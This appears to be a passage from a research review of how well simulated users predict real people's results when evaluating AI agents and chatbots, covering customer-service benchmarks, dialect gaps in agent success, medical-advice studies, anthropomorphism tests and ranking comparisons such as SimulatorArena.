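The fifth measure, evaluation, describes how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. It is 100 minus the average difference, as a percentage of the scale. The sixth is the calibration error, subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100. The index is the plain average of all six. The best simulator overall was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model:

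| Measure | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| 100 × (1 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

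DeepSeek-V3.1 lost more points on communication style than on any other measure. It matched people's reactions to errors almost as well as another group of people did, at least by these word counts.

The behaviour scores compare only averages. If half of all customers wrote two words per turn and the other half wrote 18, a simulator that always wrote ten would score 100 for length, even though no real customer wrote turns of that length. The scores may therefore be too high for a simulator whose customers are all alike, one of the faults Zhou and colleagues found.

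Newer and more capable models did not reliably score higher, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, ranking 27th of 31. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users in the coding conversations that Mehri and colleagues studied, so a developer can't assume that a simulator suited to one kind of product will suit another.

The ranking of simulators changed little with another agent. When Zhou and colleagues ran five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, only two neighbouring simulators swapped places. But they compared these conversations with the same human conversations as before, in which people had talked to GPT-5.2.

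### Outcomes match better than behaviour

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th on the index, but it has the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators, at 0.081, which equals the error between separate groups of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B follow at 0.086 and 0.087. DeepSeek-V3.1 leads the index but ranks 14th on calibration, at 0.119. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed would do better to choose a simulator by calibration error than by the index, where calibration counts for only a sixth of the score.

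A simulator's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between its overall success rate and the human one, because opposite errors cancel in the overall rates but not in the calibration error. A simulator with an error of 0.081 must therefore give an overall success rate within about 8 points of the human one. The simulator that gave 77.8% is 14 points off, so its calibration error is at least 0.14. Depending on the simulator, a developer can get a usable estimate or a badly inflated one, and needs human results to know which it is.

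However, matching the human figure of 0.081 is easier than it sounds. Each group of participants provided one conversation per task, and Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. If the tasks were spread evenly, each level would contain 33 conversations from each group, and two groups of interchangeable people would differ by roughly 0.08 by chance. Most of the human error may therefore be noise, and the study can't detect faults in a simulator that are smaller than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored best of 31 on a noisy measure, so it would probably do slightly worse in a repeat.

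### Asking the simulator to be difficult

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator what real customers do. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and get annoyed at errors. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Usual prompt | Realism prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
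| Words in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Uncertain turns | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns with emotional language | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and less forthcoming, as intended. But it also became twice as uncertain as people, and showed less emotion despite instructions to be frustrated. Success rates with it moved further from those with people. The test covered only one prompt for one model, and with only 50 tasks the calibration figures are noisy. Still, it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that giving a simulator a "realistic" persona makes its results more accurate.

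*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead used human data to determine the instructions. The researchers started with a program that writes ten personas for each task. They ran conversations with these personas and scored the conversations on how likely the customer was to be human, as estimated by a trained classifier, and on how well the ten personas together covered the range of real customers' behaviour. A language model then rewrote the program to improve the scores, for up to 70 rounds. The human examples were the conversations Zhou and colleagues had collected. The researchers kept some tasks aside for the final comparison.

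On the retail tasks, with a Qwen model as the customer, the average of the four behaviour scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. Personas that a language model simply invented scored only 37.2. The search had optimised similar measures, so part of this gain was to be expected. But in a blind test with a DeepSeek model as the customer, annotators judged the customer to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as for real people (80.0%) and far more often than for the ordinary simulator (46.5%).

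The resulting instructions were much more concrete than "be impatient". One was to "answer only one requested field at a time", and another was to leave the order number out of the opening message. But the comparison doesn't include calibration error, so it doesn't show whether these more human-sounding simulated customers also produce success rates closer to those with real people.

### When the score and the customer disagree

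So far, "success" has meant that the agent passed τ-bench's automatic check. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also said whether the agent had completed their task, and they were about as likely to report success when it had failed the check as when it had passed. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of the conversations that passed, they thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality also hardly differed between conversations that passed and those that failed.

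Either the check or the participant may be wrong in a given case. The check fails an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected but acceptable way, and later audits found faulty tasks and scoring errors in this version of the test. But participants can't see the database, so they can't tell when an agent says it has exchanged a lamp but has actually ordered the wrong model. A real customer would find out when the parcel arrived, but participants fill in the survey before then.

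Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In many tasks, company policy forbids what the customer wants, and the agent should refuse. Participants could answer that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy that it had clearly explained. The check passed 81% of the conversations that got this answer. Part of the 33% may therefore be refusals in which the agent did its job but the customer didn't get what they wanted.

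The live test in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also found a large gap between the automatic check and users' own judgement. Its 36 participants had 239 conversations with two versions of an agent, one trained only with the ordinary simulator and one also trained with the fitted personas. The first version passed the check in 29.5% of conversations and the second in 36.4%, while participants thought they had succeeded in 56.0% and 62.6%. The version trained with the personas did about 7 points better on both measures, but for each version the participants' figure was more than 26 points higher than the check's. With roughly 120 conversations per version, a raw difference of 7 points could easily be chance, but in an analysis that compared the versions task by task, the agent trained with the personas had about twice the odds of passing the check.

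Simulated users don't settle the disagreement, because their ratings are too generous. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 steps higher than participants had, on a scale where "no" and "yes" are only two steps apart ("partially" is in between). Its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, and it also gave a higher rating for willingness to use the agent again. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that customers enjoy talking to the agent, although the participants found it robotic.

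### Which people the simulator stands for

Seshadri and colleagues used far fewer tasks and a more varied group of participants. They chose 18 of the 115 retail tasks and removed names and personality traits from the instructions. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did two harder tasks and two easier ones. The Americans came from three age groups and were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary.

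| Group | People | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | about 40 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | about 40 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | about 40 | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | about 40 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | about 40 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
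| US, African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 22 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | about 40 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | about 40 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | about 40 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers' tasks. The dialect gap remained highly significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, task difficulty and repeated conversations from the same person. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for Standard American English speakers. Among people over 55, they were about 3.5 times as high, but this estimate depends on just 22 African American Vernacular English speakers. The differences between countries were not significant. The significance tests do not cover calibration error, so the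 ranking of groups in the last column is less certain than the dialect gap in success.

The cause of that gap is unclear. Participants reported their own dialect, and the researchers kept only people whose race and dialect went together, so the study can't separate the effect of how people write from other differences between the groups. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for African American Vernacular English speakers (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other group). But the two groups wrote turns of almost the same length and were equally polite, so the style comparisons researchers usually make would have given them no reason to expect worse results for one group.

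A single simulated success rate can't be right for both Standard American English speakers and African American Vernacular English speakers. Their true rates are 11.2 points apart, so any one estimate is at least 5.6 points off for one of the groups. Among people over 55, the gap is 18.7 points, so the estimate is more than 9 points off for one group. On these 18 tasks, the simulated success rate was 50%, which was almost exactly the rate for Standard American English speakers but more than 10 points too high for African American Vernacular English speakers. A developer who saw only the average would not see this difference.

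Naming the user's country in the prompt did not reliably reduce the calibration error. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a typical first name and a large city for each country. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians.

The simulated success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues found a 9-point difference between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 on the full set of retail tasks. They also measured success rates of 67.8% with GPT-4o and 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking. The difference between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, although it is the largest of the six possible differences between pairs of models.

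Changing the simulator may change success rates without changing which of two setups does better. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with a person, compared a GPT-4.1 agent working alone with the same agent receiving structured help from a simulated person. It repeated the comparison with four different simulators on 60 tasks. The help improved the results with every simulator, although by different amounts. But two successive versions of an agent usually differ much less than an agent with help differs from one without it.

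### How much of the miscalibration is chance

Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate tasks look easier. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by the agent's success rate in five runs with simulated users, from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks at the 0% level and with 39.0% on tasks at the 60% level.

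Sorting tasks by their simulated results would produce part of this pattern even with a perfect simulator, because tasks that fail all five runs have often had bad luck. This is regression to the mean, and its size depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that every true success rate from 0 to 100% is equally common. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected success rate of

(k + 1) / 7

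This is 14% for a task with no successes, 57% for one with three, and 86% for one with five. A perfect simulator would seem 14 points too pessimistic on the hardest tasks and 14 points too optimistic on the easiest. Its calibration error would average 8.6 points, even with unlimited human data. The measured error was 15.1 points for all US participants and 11.7 for Standard American English speakers.

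These figures are only a guide because the true mix of tasks is unknown. They suggest that regression to the mean could explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time rather than 14%. It explains almost none of the gap at the 60% level, where the expected rate was 57% and people reached 39.0%. That gap needs another explanation, but it comes from three tasks, so one unusual task could produce much of it.

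The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if all success rates are equally common, about 11 of the 18 would also move if the tasks were run five more times with nothing changed. The calibration errors they calculated with the new levels, which fell for some groups and rose for others, may also be mostly chance.

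The comparison of overall success rates is more robust. Simulated success on these tasks averages 50% by design, because the six levels average 50%. If luck in the original runs had distorted this figure, new runs should have moved away from it. The four reruns averaged 50.3%, with 46.7% in the one with less politeness and 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8% in the three with names and cities. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about 5 points less than with simulated users.

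That gap is much smaller than the 14 points between people and the most generous simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study, but the two studies are compatible. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the customer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096, so its overall success rate was also less than 10 points from the human one, even though its conversational manner was very unlike a person's.

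### People playing a part

None of the participants in either study had bought anything. They played customers by following written instructions, so their results could differ from those of real customers in either direction.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty, and decided who had caused each failure:

| Cause of the failure | With people | With simulated customers |
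|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The researchers attribute the high share of customer errors to the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people naturally bring to a conversation. But some of these errors may come from the role-playing. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. The participant playing the customer should ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to cheaper versions, and finally to cancel the whole order, moving on only if the previous request is impossible. A participant who skips a step fails the task. A real customer has no script to forget and could change their mind halfway without making an error. Human success rates in these studies may therefore be too low, and the simulators may do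 better partly because they follow written instructions more carefully.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that participants had played the role properly and answered the survey seriously. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and found that GPT-5 had wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. Such a filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the confused or uncooperative customers that a test with people should include.

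Real customers also have more at stake than paid participants, since they would care whether the refund arrived. Someone about to miss a flight may get angrier, give up sooner, or work much harder to be understood.

The live test in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tried to make the role-playing more natural. The screen revealed facts to participants as the conversation went on, as if the customer were remembering them, so participants couldn't copy the whole brief into their first message. Cards also suggested what to do next, but a language model chose the suggestions, so even these human customers took some of their cues from a model.

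## Controlled studies with the public: medical advice and effects on users

A medical chatbot can only give advice, unlike a customer-service agent, which can issue a refund itself. Whether a sick person calls an ambulance or rests at home depends on what they tell the chatbot and how they interpret its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK made such decisions with a chatbot's help, then repeated the study with simulated patients.

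### How people did with a medical chatbot

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed on the right course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

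Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

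When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in at most about 48% of cases.

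Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between models and people in identifying conditions. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list was more likely to include a correct condition, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. GPT-4o and Command R+ alone still did better than any group of participants, but Llama 3's lead of a few points over its users was not statistically significant.

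### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how far the correct information got:

| Share of cases in which | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| a relevant condition came up in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
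| the participant named a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the share fell by 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with symptoms of gallstones didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

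Two participants described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Doctors interview patients instead of relying on them to know which details matter.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations they focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others they gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. One chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

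Participants were poor at picking out the correct condition even when the chatbot suggested it. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, interviewed people who used symptom checkers or language models. They found that users let the technology gather and analyse information, but combined it and made the final decision themselves.

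Comparing conversation records would not reveal this part of the problem, because participants make their decisions after the conversation. An LLM judge that checked whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition would pass about two thirds of the conversations, but participants went on to name a relevant condition in roughly half as many.

### The same study with simulated patients

For the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient. Bean and colleagues adapted its instructions from earlier research on simulated medical conversations. They told the model that it was a patient without medical knowledge who had to assess its symptoms with help from an AI model. It had to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and stay in character. They also told it not to invent symptoms and threatened a penalty for doing so.

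The simulated patient received the scenario and the same two questions as the human participants. It started a conversation with one of the three chatbots and continued until it had answered both questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, or 300 in total.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients | People using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
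| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

For identifying conditions, the simulation predicted people's results better than testing the models alone did. It showed that much of the models' knowledge would be lost in conversation, although it still overestimated people's success by at least 26 points. For choosing a course of action, the simulation added almost nothing. The simulated patients scored within a point of the models alone, which suggested that almost nothing was lost in conversation, but people scored at least 13 points lower.

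The simulated patients were also far too alike in their choices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If ten people each had a 43% chance of choosing correctly, the overall rate in the human study, they would all be right or all be wrong about once in 260 tries. A developer who saw all ten choose correctly might conclude that a scenario was safe, even if many real patients would get it wrong.

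The reported margin of error for the 57.3% is 5.6 points, calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. But the conversations in each group of ten nearly all end the same way, so each group provides little more information than a single conversation. As an estimate for medical problems in general, rather than for these ten scenarios, the 57.3% has a margin of error of at least 18 points.

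Bean and colleagues also checked whether people did better in the scenarios where simulated patients did better. For each chatbot, they fitted a straight line through the ten scenarios:

human success rate = a + b × simulated success rate

If b is 0.33, people's success rate is 3.3 points higher on average for every 10-point increase in the simulated success rate. If b is 0, the simulated rate doesn't help predict the human rate.

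| Value of b | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of action | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The researchers call the results for the course of action "only weakly predictive", but these slopes are not correlations, and a low slope partly reflects how alike the simulated patients were. Nearly all the simulated patients' scores were 0% or 100%, so the slope b is roughly the difference in people's success rate between scenarios that simulated patients always got right and those they always got wrong. For GPT-4o that difference is about 33 points, which would be useful to know. A slope of 1 would be possible only if people were also always right or always wrong.

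The simulated patients may therefore have given some indication of which decisions people would find hard. They gave no indication for the conditions, where all three slopes are close to zero or negative. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the margins of error are wide enough that a moderate relationship could still exist. Even so, a developer couldn't have used these results to predict which illnesses people would fail to recognise.

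### Newer chatbots and better simulated patients

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much better ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

Their evidence against simulation is also narrower than their evidence about chatbots. They tried only one model as the patient, with one set of instructions, and added this experiment after preregistering the human study. They told the model to use simple language and short messages, but not to forget to mention things or misjudge what matters. A common type of simulated patient failed in this experiment, but other types might not.

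Some newer simulators give information more like people do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tested UserLM-2.0, a model trained to play users. It revealed less in the early turns than other simulators, and by the end it had revealed 90% of what it was supposed to. But it was still too wordy. People used 34 words for each part of their request, at least 40% fewer than any simulator in the test. They also repeated themselves a lot, and a third of their turns contained nothing new.

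A simulator like this might leave out symptoms, as participants did in Bean and colleagues' study. It wouldn't necessarily reproduce what participants decided after the conversation, because it learns only from people's messages. To learn that, it would need data that links conversations to decisions, which ordinary chat logs rarely contain.

Because the symptoms were invented, the study also can't show whether real patients would do better or worse than its participants. The participants weren't in pain or afraid, and could reread their symptoms on the screen. Real patients might describe their symptoms less clearly under stress, but they can also answer questions the scenarios don't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on a particular spot.

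Recent medical tests mostly leave the user out. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, which underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of non-urgent cases. The study used written cases rather than conversations with patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, and the researchers warn that the results don't show that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

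Google had a chatbot take medical histories from 98 patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians supervised every conversation and never needed to end one under the safety rules set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot made patients better off.

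A randomised trial in biology offers some evidence on whether people still struggle with newer models. The trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), compared novices who could use language models for laboratory tasks with novices who had only the internet. On a cloning task, the group with language models requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials about equally often. The models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so users' difficulties only partly explain this result. Over eight weeks, the novices with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

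Repeating the medical study with a current chatbot would be cheap. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, conversations and code. They paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. The part with human participants took less than eight weeks.

### A test in which simulation gave the right answer

Simulated users did better in a study of how human-like chatbots seem. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) counted 14 chatbot behaviours in simulated conversations to see whether the counts would predict how human-like a chatbot seemed to real people. The behaviours included claiming to have a body, expressing feelings, showing empathy and using "I".

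The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot had most enjoyed doing as a child, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro adapt each one to eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning, giving 960 opening messages. Gemini then played the user for five turns with each of four chatbots. Three LLM judges looked for 13 of the behaviours in the chatbots' replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. For the use of "I" and similar pronouns, the researchers simply counted the words.

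The conversations revealed more than a test of single replies would have, because for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. All four chatbots showed a similar mix of behaviours, with a lot of reassurance and first-person language. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

To check the simulated user, the researchers had crowdworkers rate both sides of 290 conversations for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The simulated user averaged 4.46 and the chatbots 3.47, but there were no real users in these conversations to compare the simulated user with. In a further check on some of the chatbots, using other models or personas as the user didn't change which broad types of behaviour were most common.

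Ibrahim and colleagues then recruited 1,101 people and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to behave in a human-like way often and the other only rarely, and the simulated test had confirmed that their behavior differed greatly. After talking for 10 to 20 minutes, people rated the more human-like version 4 out of 5 on average and the other 3.25. A random user of the more human-like version has about a 71% chance of giving a higher rating than a random user of the other, counting ties as half.

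People also described the more human-like version of the chatbot in more human terms, as measured with a language model. Their wording was typically estimated to be four times as likely to suit a person as a thing for that version, and three times as likely for the other.

The simulated test therefore ranked the two versions correctly. But this was only one pair, which the researchers had designed to be very different. The experiment doesn't show whether the test could rank the four ordinary chatbots, whose profiles were much more similar. It also doesn't compare how often the behaviours appeared with people and with simulated users, so the simulated frequencies could be too high or too low.

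The different results of the two studies make sense because a simulated user with unrealistic habits can test a chatbot's claims about itself much better than it can predict whether a patient will recognise a gallstone attack. The simulated user only has to give the chatbot an opportunity to claim that it had a childhood, and the result depends mostly on the chatbot. Recognising a gallstone attack depends on what the patient mentions and believes, so the simulated user has to reproduce both realistically.

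Even so, the simulated conversations measured only the chatbots' behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues needed answers from human participants to find out how that behaviour affected people's impressions.

### Effects that take weeks to appear

Some effects on users cannot be seen in a single conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI studied whether talking to ChatGPT affects loneliness and contact with other people. They asked participants to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

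The assigned conditions had no significant effects on participants' well-being, but the study could easily have missed small ones. If the three topic groups were equally large, a simple comparison of two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that more than 40% of conversations in the group with personal topics were about emotional support and empathy, far more than in the other groups. The trial still found no significant difference in loneliness between the groups, although someone who compared only the conversation records might have expected them to end the month in quite different states.

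Fang and colleagues did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This is much weaker evidence of harm than a difference between the assigned groups would have been, because nobody assigned people to use it more. Lonely people may simply have talked to it longer. The observed difference between heavy and light users has two parts:

observed difference = effect of heavier use + difference that would exist anyway

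Suppose heavy users end the month with an average loneliness score of 2.4 and light users with 2.0. If the heavy users would have scored 2.3 with light use, heavier use raised their loneliness by only 0.1, and the other 0.3 comes from existing differences between the groups. A company can calculate the 0.4 gap from its logs, but not how much of it heavier use caused. Randomly assigning people to heavy or light use makes the part due to existing differences zero on average, because the groups then differ at the start only by chance.

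The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without any chatbot, because every group used one. Its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), acknowledges this and adds that four weeks may be too short and that the outcomes were self-reported. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. For 21 days, people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

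The control group was just as important in the medical study. Without it, a developer might think the chatbot had helped every user who named a relevant condition. The conversations can't show what those users would have answered with a search engine, but the control group shows that people without a chatbot did better on average. Users' opinions wouldn't have revealed this either, because people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions.

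A control group of simulated patients would be hard to build. GPT-4o names a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the scenario, so a simulated patient without a chatbot would have to imitate a person who doesn't know the answer. The result would depend on how accurate that imitation was, and the developer would need data from people to check it. Bean and colleagues simulated only the three chatbot groups.

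Random assignment has its own drawback, since it changes how people come to use the system. Participants who had to discuss set topics every day were not using ChatGPT as they would at home. According to the companion paper, this probably lowered its measures of how much they used the chatbot for emotional purposes. In the later analysis, emotional support from the chatbot was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. A trial that assigns everyone a topic can therefore underestimate the benefit to people who would have chosen that topic themselves.

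## Do simulated users rank systems as people do?

A developer choosing between two assistants needs to know which is better, but doesn't need accurate success rates. Simulated users that are too polite and forthcoming could still pick the better assistant if they overrate both by about the same amount. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of human-like chatbots, two versions of Gemini ranked in the right order in simulated conversations, but the researchers had designed those versions to be very different. Most choices involve more systems, some of which perform similarly.

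### Nine assistants as tutors and co-writers

The strongest evidence for replacing people in such comparisons comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), in which 107 crowdworkers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, ranging from GPT-4o to the much weaker Phi-3 models. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored the person through a maths problem, and in 459 it helped them write an email, a blog post or fiction. People chose their own problem or topic, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers adjusted the ratings for how generous each person was.

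GPT-4o then played the user in the same situations, with the same assistants. It also acted as the LLM judge, rating each assistant on the finished conversation. Given only the task and some background, the simulated user wrote far too much, averaging 90 words per message in the maths conversations, compared with 16 for people.

To correct this, the researchers had GPT-4o read each human conversation and write a profile of that person. A maths profile could cover three things:

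- how well the person knew each concept the problem required, from "knows well" to "not introduced"
- 12 features of their writing, such as spelling and mathematical notation
- 17 features of how they interacted, such as message length, how often they asked for clarification and how they expressed confusion

When the simulated users had no profile, the ratings from their conversations had a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) with people's ratings of 0.61 in maths and 0.55 in document writing. The best profiles raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. In maths, the best profile described only how the person interacted, while the full profile reached just 0.65, probably because the model followed each instruction less reliably when it had more of them.

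These are the best results from eight kinds of profile. The other seven scored between 0.62 and 0.75 in maths and between 0.58 and 0.70 in writing, so a developer who had to choose a profile in advance should expect a smaller gain. For documents, giving the simulator only the range of message lengths from the human conversation worked as well as the full profile, with a correlation of 0.71.

Using GPT-4o as the judge limits how high these figures can go. When it rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 in maths and 0.89 in writing. A simulator that reproduced every human message would therefore score about 0.83 in maths, and the best profile came close to that. In writing, much of the shortfall still comes from the simulator.

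A better judge could raise this limit. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested simulators trained to rate the assistant after each turn. On the conversations Dou and colleagues collected, these simulators matched people's ratings better than prompted models of every size tested. But the simulators were reading human conversations rather than holding their own, so this tests only their ratings.

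### What the 27 groups measure

The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 describe neither single conversations nor the ranking of the nine assistants. Dou and colleagues divided each assistant's conversations into three groups, by difficulty in maths and by type of document in writing, and averaged the ratings in each group. One of the 27 maths groups, for example, is Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest problems. The researchers chose this level because averaging removes some of the noise in single ratings, while nine assistants alone give few points to compare. They also published the results for the other two levels:

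| Rank correlation with people's ratings | Maths, no profile | Maths, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Agreement on single conversations is low partly because people differ from one another. When two people happened to use the same assistant for the same maths problem, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of cases. In 35% of cases, one reached the correct answer and the other didn't. A developer therefore can't rely on one simulated conversation to predict how one person will fare, but the average over many conversations could still be useful.

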